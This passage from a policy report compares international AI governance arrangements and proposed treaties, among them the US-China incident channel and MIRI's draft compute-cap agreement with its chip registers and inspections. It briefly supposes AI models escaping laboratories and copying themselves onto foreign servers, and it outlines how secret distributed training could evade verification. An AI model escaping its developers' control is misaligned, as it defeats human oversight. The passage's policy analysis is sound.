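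This was a political understanding, and *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) describes the summit as ending without a formal AI agreement. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

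Cold War precedents suggest that these details matter. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might involve a nuclear weapon detonating. Both sides knew what that meant, whereas "AI incident" could mean anything from a chatbot leaking data to an AI system copying itself onto foreign servers. A channel also works only if the other side answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call.

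Some Chinese participants seem to want firmer rules. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post from an account linked to Chinese state television, lists three possible topics for November. The first is a shared classification of risks, including a definition of serious loss of control. The second is reporting rules that would specify which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what happens if a country fails to report. The third is bringing more countries into the discussion. On the American side, Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to maintain human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*.

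These lists overlap a good deal. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an article for the Chinese magazine Caixin, Gilad Abiri also argues that the China-US dialogue on AI should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Caixin published the article on 24 November, when the dialogue was still due to take place that month.

Either government may still hesitate to use the channel, because reporting that a model has escaped means admitting a failure and revealing something about how capable the country's models are. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, developers can become less careful when they know how close a rival is. An alert that describes the danger without revealing the underlying capability would reduce this problem, but the two would often be hard to separate.

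Analysts quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) expected modest steps at most. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said that the United States and China both want to avoid a catastrophe but value AI for global competition, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult. Xi told the summit that AI should always remain under human control. Trump had said earlier that month that "whoever wins with AI wins". His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

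### The American alternative

Four days after Xi's visit ended, Trump signed an agreement with American companies instead of other states. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk for xAI. The accord is two pages long and describes four layers of control for frontier models:

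- The company monitors a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure that it does not hack into other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls independently.
- A committee of independent board members receives reports from all of them and oversees repairs.

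Banks and other large companies use similar layers to manage financial risk, and the accord might improve safety if companies follow it. An auditor who finds that a company has ignored its own alarms is more useful than another statement of principles. But the top layer, a board committee, is still part of the company. The accord creates no legal requirements, though its signatories accepted that writing the measures into law might eventually make sense. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves.

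The accord is more inclusive than the Paris Declaration. Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed Trump's accord but not Macron's declaration, while OpenAI and Anthropic signed both. The accord does not include Microsoft or any Chinese developer.

The United States will also join other countries when the purpose suits it. In November it signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The group aims to prevent the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive AI technology, according to Combs (2026), *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*. Keeping powerful models from thieves reduces some risks, but it also protects the American lead, which is how China saw it. The Chinese foreign ministry objected to "closed and exclusive" circles in AI, as reported by China News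 Service on 16 November (translated).

### What a partial coalition can do

Access to markets is the strongest tool that countries without frontier developers have. Suppose a company earns $10 billion a year in a coalition's countries. It would pay $1 billion for independent testing to stay in those markets, but it would leave them if the coalition told it to abandon a model worth $20 billion worldwide. A coalition can therefore obtain precautions that cost companies less than access to its market is worth to them. These include testing and disclosure, but perhaps not the restraint that matters most for existential risk.

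Market rules are also most effective when a company wants to sell something. A laboratory can use a powerful model internally for months, to write code or help design its successor, before offering it to customers. To influence that internal use, a coalition would have to threaten to restrict sales of the company's other products, and the company's home government might retaliate.

Members give up much less by sharing alerts and adopting common standards. If a model escapes from a laboratory in California, a warning helps Norway and Kenya protect their networks whether or not China receives it. Once several large markets accept one format for safety tests or incident reports, a developer has good reason to use it everywhere. The Paris signatories could make progress on both without American consent, especially with OpenAI and Anthropic taking part. But an alert system that lacks Google, Meta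 and the Chinese developers will still miss many incidents.

No coalition can inspect a data centre in the United States or China, or order a halt there, unless that country's government agrees. The states behind the Finnish and Norwegian call and the Paris Declaration together have at most a tenth of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. If the danger were proportional to computing power, these states could remove at most a tenth of it by stopping all their own AI work.

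Partial coalitions sometimes grow into nearly universal ones. About two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and its restrictions on trade with non-members gave other countries a reason to join. But the United States, then the largest producer of the chemicals it covered, was among the first to sign. An AI coalition would find the same strategy much harder if it had to begin by restricting trade with its most important supplier.

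| Arrangement | Scope | Cost-sharing | Amount of risk reduction | Inclusion | Verification with enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Human rights; defence and most research exempt | Members fund its meetings | Little | US signed but has not ratified; no China | Members report on themselves |
| WAICO | Mainly access and development | "Joint contribution" as a principle | None visible yet | China, but not the US | None among its stated purposes |
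| Finnish and Norwegian call | Control of frontier AI | Asks for wider access to expertise | None directly | Neither power | Proposed for a future institution |
| Paris Declaration | Includes loss of control | Shared test results | Some, if companies keep their promises | Two leading US developers, neither power | Outside evaluation, no penalties |
| US-China channel | Serious incidents, not yet defined | Small costs | Possibly large in a crisis | Both powers | None |

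The US-China channel is the least detailed of the five but may be the most valuable, since a single timely warning could stop an accident from turning into a conflict. It would do little to prevent the accident itself. To do that, the two governments would need something like the standards and verification in the Finnish and Norwegian call, which neither has signed. Both belong to the G20, where Burnham hopes to use Britain's coming presidency to broker an agreement, but the United States has already asked the G20 not to govern AI.

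## Proposed treaty bodies for AI

No coalition formed since 2024 can send an inspector into a data centre or stop a training run, in which a developer creates a model by adjusting it on large amounts of data. Lawyers, researchers and some AI companies have proposed international bodies with these powers. Most designs borrow from existing institutions for nuclear material, aviation or physics.

### One treaty for several technologies

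Grant Wilson made the legal proposal closest to the 2002 framework in *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law* (2013), which calls for a single binding treaty on nanotechnology, bioengineering and AI. Wilson, a lawyer at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American research group, thought that only bioengineering posed an immediate danger and that the other two would become dangerous later. He wanted one treaty because he expected the fields to merge, and because states could add new dangers to it without negotiating from scratch. He thought every state had to join, since dangerous work could otherwise move to wherever it was legal. His example was Richard Seed, an American physicist who threatened to clone a human in Mexico or Japan if the United States banned it.

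Wilson would give broad powers to a panel of scientists, lawyers, officials and representatives of the public, modelled on the US Environmental Protection Agency. If there were "reasonable grounds for concern" about a technology, the panel could restrict or ban it in every member state until its developers showed that the risk was acceptable. Even if nobody could estimate the probability of a disaster, states might have to guard against the worst case if the cost was modest. One such precaution would be a failsafe in any superintelligent AI that controls weapons. Laboratories doing dangerous work would register internationally, give notice of certain experiments and open their records to inspectors.

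Bostrom had suggested a public watchdog for dangerous physics experiments. Wilson examined the case of the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, whose own scientists assessed its safety. Opponents tried to stop it in court and failed. Wilson proposed national "science courts" or an international court to hear such disputes. For some activities, the developer would have to prove that the danger was acceptable.

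Wilson's treaty covers a wider range of existential risks than any institution that governments have since created for AI. It would also let a majority of states change the rules for all. States accept something similar under the Montreal Protocol, but few would let other countries vote on a technology central to their economies and armed forces. Wilson explains how one unregulated country could undo the treaty, but his recommendations include little to get reluctant countries to join.

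### Eight functions, and who performs them

Ten years later, researchers were designing institutions for AI alone. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists eight functions that international bodies might perform. Several members of the team worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, so interest in such bodies extended beyond the industry's critics. The table compares the paper's list with the arrangements that existed in December 2026.

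| Function | Who performs it internationally |
|---|---|
| Support safety research | National AI safety institutes, on a small scale |
| Build agreement on opportunities and risks | The UN Panel on AI and the International AI Safety Report |
| Develop frontier AI | Nobody |
| Spread access to AI | WAICO plans to |
| Set safety standards | The institutes' network, for test methods only |
| Help countries apply standards | The same network, through shared tools and guidance |
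| Monitor compliance | Nobody worldwide; the EU in its own market |
| Control inputs such as chips | Individual states, through export controls |

Ho and colleagues group these functions into four possible institutions: a commission of experts, a body that sets standards and perhaps monitors compliance, a partnership that distributes advanced AI, and a joint project on safety research. Governments began with the commission, which requires the least of them. Ho and colleagues thought it should be relevant to policy without prescribing it, and the UN Panel's co-chairs now describe their own role in almost the same words.

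### Inspecting, certifying and doing research together

In May 2023, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for superintelligence. An international authority could inspect the systems of any project above a certain level of capability or computing power, including OpenAI's own, require audits and restrict how the developer used them. They wanted the agency to concentrate on existential risk and let individual countries decide matters such as what an AI may say. That scope is almost exactly the same as that of the framework Bostrom called for in 2002.

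Ho and colleagues warn that more intrusive monitoring is harder to agree on. States may fear that others will cheat in secret, or that inspectors will learn things useful to a rival. An agency also needs standards to inspect against, but international standards usually take years to write, and a frontier model can be out of date within a year.

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose a less intrusive design, an International AI Organization that would certify governments rather than companies or individual projects. It would check whether each country's oversight of AI met an international standard. Members could then refuse to import goods if any part of the supply chain used AI from an uncertified country. GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* names the UN agencies for civil aviation and shipping as models.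 In aviation, if a country's safety oversight fails, its airlines can lose the right to land abroad.

Unlike a voluntary code, certification gives holdouts a commercial reason to join. But while customs officers can see where an aircraft is registered, they cannot tell whether an engineer designed a pump with an uncertified AI system. Members would have to rely on company records, as they do when they try to keep out goods made with forced labour. The import ban would also work much better against a small country than against the United States or China, because members would lose a large share of their own trade by shutting out either one. The proposal covers civilian AI, so a military laboratory could remain outside it.

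Research is the easiest of these activities to share. European states founded CERN in 1954 to pay for particle physics machines that few of them could afford alone. Ho and colleagues describe a version for AI that would give leading researchers computing power and access to advanced models for safety work. Companies might refuse that access, and the project could draw safety researchers away from the companies where they are most needed. Under other proposals, countries would build frontier AI together instead of racing. CERN is a weaker precedent for these proposals because it publishes its results, whereas a joint AI laboratory might have to guard the model it produced. The laboratory would also end the race only if its members closed their own projects.

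### The 2025 draft agreement

A few researchers have written treaty texts rather than outlines. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is an early draft of a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, based partly on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) later produced a draft with a commentary on each article. Under its former name, the Singularity Institute, it took part in the 2001 meeting where Bostrom first gave his talk.

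Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They want to postpone it, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to make it safe. Their draft limits the number of arithmetic operations a developer may use in training:

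| Operations used | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Advance approval and monitoring |
| More than 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| More than 10²³ to train an existing model further | Prohibited |

These limits are strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the frontier in 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, and between 50 and 100 existing models had already passed 10²⁴. Developers could keep using those models but could not make large changes to them. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody can predict a model's capabilities before training it, and because better methods can produce more capable models with the same number of operations. They call their figures guesses and expect negotiators to revise them. Their precedent for setting limits below existing levels is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the United States and other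 naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships.

Limits on training would be hard to enforce unless inspectors knew where the chips were. The draft therefore covers every group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100s. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so very few hobbyists would own that many. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each country would move all such groups into declared facilities and submit a register of their locations, types, numbers and, where possible, serial numbers. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely.

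An executive council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. Each could veto any decision, including the admission of a third member. A technical body under the council would approve training runs, keep the registers and maintain a list of permitted training methods. Its director could tighten a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

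### One training run under the draft's rules

Suppose a company in a member country wants to train a new model with 5 × 10²³ operations on 1,024 H100s. If it uses 8-bit arithmetic and gets half the chips' top speed, as Scher and colleagues assume in their own calculations, the run takes just under six days. The paperwork would probably take longer:

1. The chips are far above the limit of 16, so they must already be in a declared facility.
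2. The government reports the run to the technical body before it starts, with all the code, all the training data and an estimate of the operations.
3. American and Chinese inspectors at the site check that the code uses only permitted methods. Both countries' inspectors must approve the run in writing, and either can refuse.
4. During training, the technical body can ask for copies of the unfinished model and order a pause if it shows worrying abilities.
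5. Afterwards, the technical body can test the finished model and use the results to decide whether the limits are still low enough.

To match DeepSeek-V3's 3 × 10²⁴ operations instead, the company would need to run the same chips for about 34 days, which the draft would prohibit. The technical body could make an exception for uses such as self-driving cars or medical technology.

Someone training in secret on 16 H100s, the most that anyone may keep outside a declared facility, would reach 10²² operations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. With 100 such groups in different places, at a cost of about $50 million, they could reach 10²⁴ in a week if the chips worked together as efficiently as in one building. Slow connections make that very difficult, but researchers could find ways around the problem. The draft therefore counts chips as one group if they work together,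 wherever they are, and prohibits research on training across scattered sites.

### What inspectors could check

The technical body would have to find the chips, watch the sites and work out what the chips were doing. The table summarises how feasible Scher and colleagues considered each task in 2025.

| Task | Main methods | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Track new chips | Monitoring of factories and sales | Feasible while few companies make them |
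| Find large data centres | Satellite images, power use, public reports | Easy at 100,000 chips, probably feasible at 10,000 |
| Find small groups of chips | Sales records, police work, whistleblowers | Unclear at 1,000, difficult below 100 |
| Distinguish training from ordinary use | Declared workloads, network limits, inspectors on site | Feasible with continuous physical access |
| Monitor chips remotely | Security features in the chips | Two to five years of development |
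| Detect dangerous use of finished models | Monitoring of what the models do | Unclear |

The operator would declare which workloads its chips had run, and inspectors could rerun some of them to see whether the results matched. Inspectors could also install slow network cables, which would hinder training more than running a finished model, because with the methods of 2025 training requires chips to exchange far more data. If no method gave enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would make sure that they stayed off.

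Remote monitoring would be less intrusive, but present chips are not secure enough for it. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 study's estimate of two to five years for developing the new security features, and had seen no significant progress since. They think adding the features to existing chips could take another one or two years, for a total of three to seven. Another 2025 study, by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six layers of verification, from security features in chips to whistleblower programmes. Some of the technology it describes had not yet been built or thoroughly tested.

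States could therefore start with chip registers and inspectors at large sites, and add remote monitoring later. The larger gap is in controlling how finished models are used. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models could do little to advance the creation of superintelligence, so inspectors could concentrate on training. Developers have since handed more of their own research to AI. The draft's commentary acknowledges that a model able to automate much of this research would also require controls on its use, which would be more invasive.

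### How far AI resembles nuclear material

Bostrom wrote in 2002 that a watertight ban would be especially hard to achieve for technologies that, unlike nuclear weapons, need neither rare materials nor large manufacturing plants. He thought nanotechnology might be one. By this standard, frontier AI currently resembles nuclear weapons more than nanotechnology. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns. The largest data centres are also hard to hide because of their size and power use. However, China is developing its own supply chain, so the bottlenecks in chip production may not last.

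Taiwan's status is disputed and it is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear facilities under an agreement that also includes the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for Taiwan's chip factories.

The resemblance to nuclear safeguards weakens over time. The IAEA still assumes that a bomb takes about 8 kilograms of plutonium, but the number of operations needed to reach a given level of AI capability has fallen by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, 10²² operations, which 16 H100s can perform in a week, would achieve what 10²⁴ achieve now. To keep the same control over capability, the limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year and below one after three.

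The draft restricts research as well as chips. Governments would prohibit work that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and would also ban teaching or publishing it. The technical body could interview researchers, monitor where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, few enough to keep track of. But they admit that it would be much harder to detect a small team working on an entirely different approach to AI, which might need only ordinary computers.

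The IAEA is also a poor model for inspecting the strongest countries, because it cannot inspect the largest nuclear arsenals. An AI agency would have to begin with the United States and China. The arms control treaties between Washington and Moscow are a closer comparison, because each side checked the other and could retaliate if it found a breach.

Other countries would have to retaliate quickly, because a site with 100,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the draft's limit, in about 12 days, using the same assumptions about speed as before. Inspectors living at the site would know immediately if its owner expelled them, but the draft gives a government five days to explain itself. Destroying the chips would give other countries much more time, perhaps a decade or longer if chip factories were destroyed too. Scher and colleagues would keep the chips because they are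 useful for other things.

### Refusing to join, and leaving

The draft gives countries a strong reason to join, because only members could own large groups of AI chips or the equipment to make them. Members would normally refuse to sell either to non-members. They could also stop non-members from renting chips over the internet, but the draft does not require this.

Under the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues, a country that tried to build superintelligence would face sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these measures failed or would take too long, any member could sabotage the project, seize the chips or attack the data centre. The attacker would have to explain its purpose publicly, limit the damage and stop once the danger had passed, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. The proposal in effect turns preemptive force, which Bostrom treated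 as a last resort, into a treaty provision. However, a non-member attacked under Article XII would not be bound by the promise not to retaliate, and might have nuclear weapons.

Members could leave with 12 months' notice, during which they would have to hand over or disable all their large groups of AI chips and their equipment for making advanced chips. A country that left could still face attack if it worked on superintelligence. North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty shows why the draft sets such strict terms for leaving. But it would be hard to make the United States or China surrender its chip industry. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options, such as switches that would let each country permanently disable the other's chips, but leave them out of the draft.

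Any member that suspects a secret site may request a challenge inspection, and the host must grant access within 24 hours. But the executive council must approve the inspection unanimously, so either of the two leading powers, the United States and China, could veto one on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the governing council votes to stop it. If either power blocked an inspection, the other would have to rely on its spies, the threat of retaliation, and whistleblowers, to whom members would offer asylum.

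### The case against a strong treaty

Some opponents fear abuse of power even without the kind of world government that Bostrom's critics worry about. Two countries would decide how much computing power everyone else may use without supervision, and could amend the treaty for all its members. Governments would also track researchers and decide which work they may publish. Scher and colleagues concede that a government could misuse such measures, but reply that without an agreement, between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. That reply is persuasive if superintelligence is close and national laws cannot restrain the companies building it. Someone who doubts either assumption has good reason to worry more about the treaty.

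A long halt would also lead to more deaths from disease if more advanced AI could have found cures sooner. The draft would allow existing models and specialised work in areas such as medical diagnosis and drug discovery, but not the benefits that only a more capable general model could provide. Many people now alive would die during a halt of several decades, and a permanent halt would be an existential disaster by Bostrom's definition. The council works by consensus, so either the United States or China could keep the halt in place after the other thought it safe to proceed. The other's only remedy would be to leave.

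An honest country could fall behind in AI if a rival secretly broke the treaty, as the Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention. Large training projects are harder to hide than a biological weapons laboratory because they need more equipment and staff, but Scher and colleagues say it is hard to predict how well their safeguards would work. A leader might eventually have to choose between trusting the treaty and racing a rival without knowing whether the rival has a secret project.

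Some critics prefer national rules to a treaty, because a parliament can pass a law without waiting for a rival country and can correct it if it turns out badly. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause would last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. If that is right, national law can improve testing and make companies pay for the harm they cause, but it cannot sustain a long halt. A treaty would still need national laws, because each member would have to create an agency and penalties to enforce it.

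### Calls for a ban, and Open Global Investment

In late 2025 tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. The statement does not specify who would judge the consensus or how to enforce the ban. MIRI's draft is one attempt to supply those details.

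The demands became more urgent after the AI incidents of mid-2026, but some were addressed to national governments. In September, Aguirre wanted every country to license AI systems, make executives criminally liable if their systems cause significant harm, and bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from its market. Governments could do all this without a treaty. The Finnish and Norwegian call of the same week proposed exploring a new international institution but did not ask for a ban.

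Bostrom himself has moved in a different direction, proposing "Open Global Investment" in a 2025 paper to govern artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. One or more companies would develop it under government rules, with stronger corporate governance than usual. People and governments worldwide could buy shares, and the host country would give assurances that it would not seize the company. States could add international agreements where these were desirable and feasible. Bostrom compared this model with a secret national project, a laboratory like CERN and an enterprise like Intelsat, the satellite organisation that many states once owned together. He thought his own model was very imperfect but more practical, especially if there was little time left.

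Shared ownership could make an AI race less dangerous. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the risk depends partly on how much each team minds losing to a rival, and a country that owns part of a rival company has less to lose if that company wins. The effect would probably be limited, because governments also worry about losing military power, which dividends would not make up for.

Open Global Investment would also be much less fair than the sharing Bostrom wanted in 2002. People who can afford shares would get most of the profits, while people who own none would still face the danger. The plan would be much easier to start than a treaty, since investors already buy shares in foreign companies, but it includes no limit on how capable a system may become.

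### The designs and the five tests

| Design | Scope | Cost-sharing | Amount of risk reduction | Inclusion | Verification with enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson's treaty | Three technologies, with room for more | Not settled | Large if all states joined | Needs every state | Inspections, courts and fines |
| Agency like the IAEA | Existential risk from AI | Not settled | Depends on its powers | Must include the leading developers | Inspections and limits on deployment |
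| Certification of countries | Civilian AI | Each country regulates itself | Moderate | Trade gives countries a reason to join | Checks on regulators, import bans |
| Joint safety research | AI safety | Members could share the bill | Depends on access to models | Open to willing states and companies | None |
| MIRI's draft | Superintelligence | Council members pay for the institution | Very large if it held | Built around the US and China | Extensive, but both can veto inspections |
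| Open Global Investment | Artificial general intelligence | Investors pay and take the profits | Uncertain | Anyone who can buy shares | Left to governments |

MIRI's draft comes closest to passing the last test, but it is also the design governments are least likely to accept soon. Scher and colleagues recognise this and describe six stages for reaching it. In the first two, the United States and China would make joint declarations, set up secure channels between senior officials and warn each other of the largest training runs. Negotiations on binding limits would come in the third. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to set up in September 2026 resembles one of the early measures, but Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI in the same week, which rules out the third stage for now.

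## Why institutions for AI appeared so quickly

Governments had worked together on other dangers on Bostrom's list before they turned to AI. Treaties on nuclear and biological weapons were decades old by 2002, and the asteroid warning network began almost ten years before the Bletchley summit. AI differs because governments created so many bodies for it in a short time and named loss of control as a danger so early, before it had caused any great disaster.

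### Eight arrangements in under three years

Between November 2023 and September 2026, governments started or agreed to start eight international arrangements on AI, about one every four months: the summits, the International AI Safety Report, the Council of Europe's convention, the network of safety institutes, the UN's Panel and Global Dialogue, WAICO and the US-China incident channel. By comparison, the UN's space committee took twelve years to get from its first team on near-Earth objects to two advisory bodies.

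States had already agreed on some principles for AI. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy, mentions the OECD's principles of May 2019, which call for AI to be fair, transparent, safe and accountable. But few politicians then worried about catastrophe. In 2018 a House of Lords committee wrote that AI's real opportunities and risks were "far more mundane" than superintelligent machines. Five years later, at Bletchley, 28 countries warned that AI could cause catastrophic harm.

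Agreements made before the harm occurs are rare, but those on AI were not the first. A protocol against blinding laser weapons took effect in 1998, before armies used them widely. It came twelve years after a state first raised the subject. *Existential Risk* (2017), a Global Priorities Project report for diplomats, uses this delay to show how slowly even a modest change in the law can come. Experts recognised climate change as a serious risk in the 1950s, but governments did not set up their scientific panel on it until 1988.

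The first AI summit, at Bletchley, took place twenty-one years after Bostrom's paper, and the UN created its Panel on AI two years after that. The response looks fast only when measured from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, eleven months before the summit. An explanation has to cover both the two decades in which little happened and the rush that followed.

### The cases against the five tests

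The table summarises the judgements on each arrangement as grades. "Yes" means that the arrangement largely meets the test. Some grades are debatable.

| Arrangement | Scope | Cost-sharing | Amount of risk reduction | Inclusion | Verification with enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid surveys and bodies | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Pandemic rules | Partly | Not yet | Unclear | Partly | No |
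| Biological Weapons Convention | Yes | Partly | Unclear | Yes | No |
| Nuclear agency and treaties | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Mirror-life guidance | Yes | No | Slight | No | In the US only |
| Nanotechnology guidelines | Partly | No | None visible | No | No |
| UN risk reports | Partly | Partly | None visible | Yes | No |
| UN Panel and Dialogue on AI | Partly | Partly | Too early to say | Partly | No |
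| AI summits and safety report | Partly | No | Slight | Partly | No |
| AI safety institutes | Partly | Partly | Unclear | Partly | Partly |
| Council of Europe convention | No | Partly | Slight | Partly | No |
| WAICO | No | Partly | None visible | Partly | No |
| Finnish and Norwegian call | Yes | No | None visible | No | No |
| Paris Declaration | Yes | Partly | Slight | Partly | No |
| US-China channel | Partly | Little to share | Unclear | Yes | No |
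| MIRI's draft treaty, on paper | Yes | Partly | Yes, if it held | Yes | Partly |

No existing AI arrangement is rated "yes" for either the amount of risk reduction or verification with enforcement. The two closest to Bostrom's subject, the Finnish and Norwegian call and the Paris Declaration, include neither the United States nor China.

### Comparing AI with other hazards

If one condition were enough to produce new institutions, other hazards that met it should have gained them too. The next table leaves out nuclear war because its main institutions are older than Bostrom's paper.

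| Hazard | Visible event | Who can cause or prevent it | Commercial stakes | Body responsible in 2002 | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | ChatGPT, 2022 | A few companies, mostly in two countries | Very large | None | Eight arrangements |
| Asteroids | Chelyabinsk, 2013 | A few space agencies | Almost none | UN space committee | Two advisory bodies |
| Pandemics | COVID-19 | Every country | Large, for vaccines | WHO | New rules in 2007, an agreement not yet in force |
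| Biological weapons | Anthrax letters, 2001 | Many laboratories | Large, in biotechnology | A convention without inspectors | A small support office |
| Mirror life | None | Few laboratories now, perhaps more later | Some, in medicines | None for peaceful research | Expert advice and US funding rules |
| Nanotechnology | None | Nobody yet | Large, for ordinary materials | None | Technical committees |

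Six hazards are too few to separate the effects of all the possible causes, especially since nearly all of those causes are present for AI. But comparing the hazards can show that some causes were not enough on their own.

### A shock without a disaster

British policy changed soon after ChatGPT appeared. The chatbot had 100 million monthly users by early 2023, as Ritchie and colleagues note, but in March Rishi Sunak's government still thought it "premature" to regulate such models. In June Sunak announced the summit. Bostrom had warned in 2002 that democracies would find it hard to act decisively before a visible demonstration of the danger, and that the demonstration might itself be an existential disaster. ChatGPT showed ministers and millions of voters how capable AI had become without causing a catastrophe.

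A visible event can explain why governments acted on AI in 2023 and not in 2013, but it does not guarantee a strong response, and worse events have led to less action. COVID-19 killed millions of people, and the Pandemic Agreement is still not in force. In the autumn of 2001, anthrax mailed to American politicians and journalists killed five people, but that December the United States still proposed ending the talks on checking compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. Governments can also act without such an event, as the American government did when it restricted funding for mirror life nineteen months after scientists warned about it.

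The incidents of mid-2026 may help explain why institutions for AI appeared so quickly. That September, the President of Finland published a call that referred to such incidents, along with warnings from scientists and executives. The US-China understanding, Trump's accord with AI companies and the Paris Declaration all followed within seven weeks, though none of them gave anyone outside a developer the power to stop a dangerous model.

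### Warnings from the people who build it

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, like dealing with pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), they included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, professors at Chinese universities, a former president of Estonia, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign.

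The dates do not quite fit the idea that this statement caused the summit. Sunak had met the same three company heads on 24 May, six days before its publication, according to the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). Their joint statement, quoted by The National (2023), already listed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats". Silicon UK's *Downing Street Acknowledges ‘Existential’ Risk Of AI* called this the first time the prime minister had publicly acknowledged such a threat.

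Two people who knew about the meeting gave a different impression in TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). They recalled Sunak asking the three men why they had signed a declaration comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Either Sunak knew of the text before it came out, or the sources were mixing up two conversations. The published statement probably helped Sunak persuade others to attend, since it gave him a long list of experts to cite.

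Scientists have warned about other hazards without getting a comparable response. The mirror-life warning, for example, led mostly to advice. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) sets out five conditions, taken from earlier research, under which experts are more likely to persuade governments:

- The issue is uncertain and already has public attention.
- The experts can reach decision-makers and understand them.
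- The policy field is coherent.
- The experts get involved early, or while the questions are still technical.
- They are credible, and more united than their opponents.

In 2023, AI experts had public attention and unusually good access, and there was almost no law on frontier models yet. Mirror-life experts also acted early, but most of the public had never heard of their subject. The AI experts' weakness was that they disagreed with each other. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called the idea that AI might kill humanity "preposterous", according to Semafor's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*.

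### Few companies and an empty field

Sunak could meet the heads of three leading AI developers together, but a meeting that small could not have represented the world's biology laboratories. Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who helped the British government prepare the summit, told TIME that governments had protocols for talking to each other but had lacked them for talking to OpenAI and Anthropic. A summit and a testing institute were ways to fill that gap.

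Regulators could also focus on very few models. The computing power used to train the most capable ones was growing about fourfold a year, according to Ritchie and colleagues, so fewer companies could afford to compete. When the EU's negotiators proposed special rules for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, only a handful of models exceeded that threshold.

But a small group of developers has a lot of bargaining power. After the Downing Street meeting, British officials asked for the weights of the companies' models, and the companies refused. TIME reports that the officials dropped the request, privately admitted it had been a mistake, and decided that keeping the companies friendly mattered more. The dispute was partly about security, since stolen weights could do great harm. Still, Britain got early access on terms the companies could accept.

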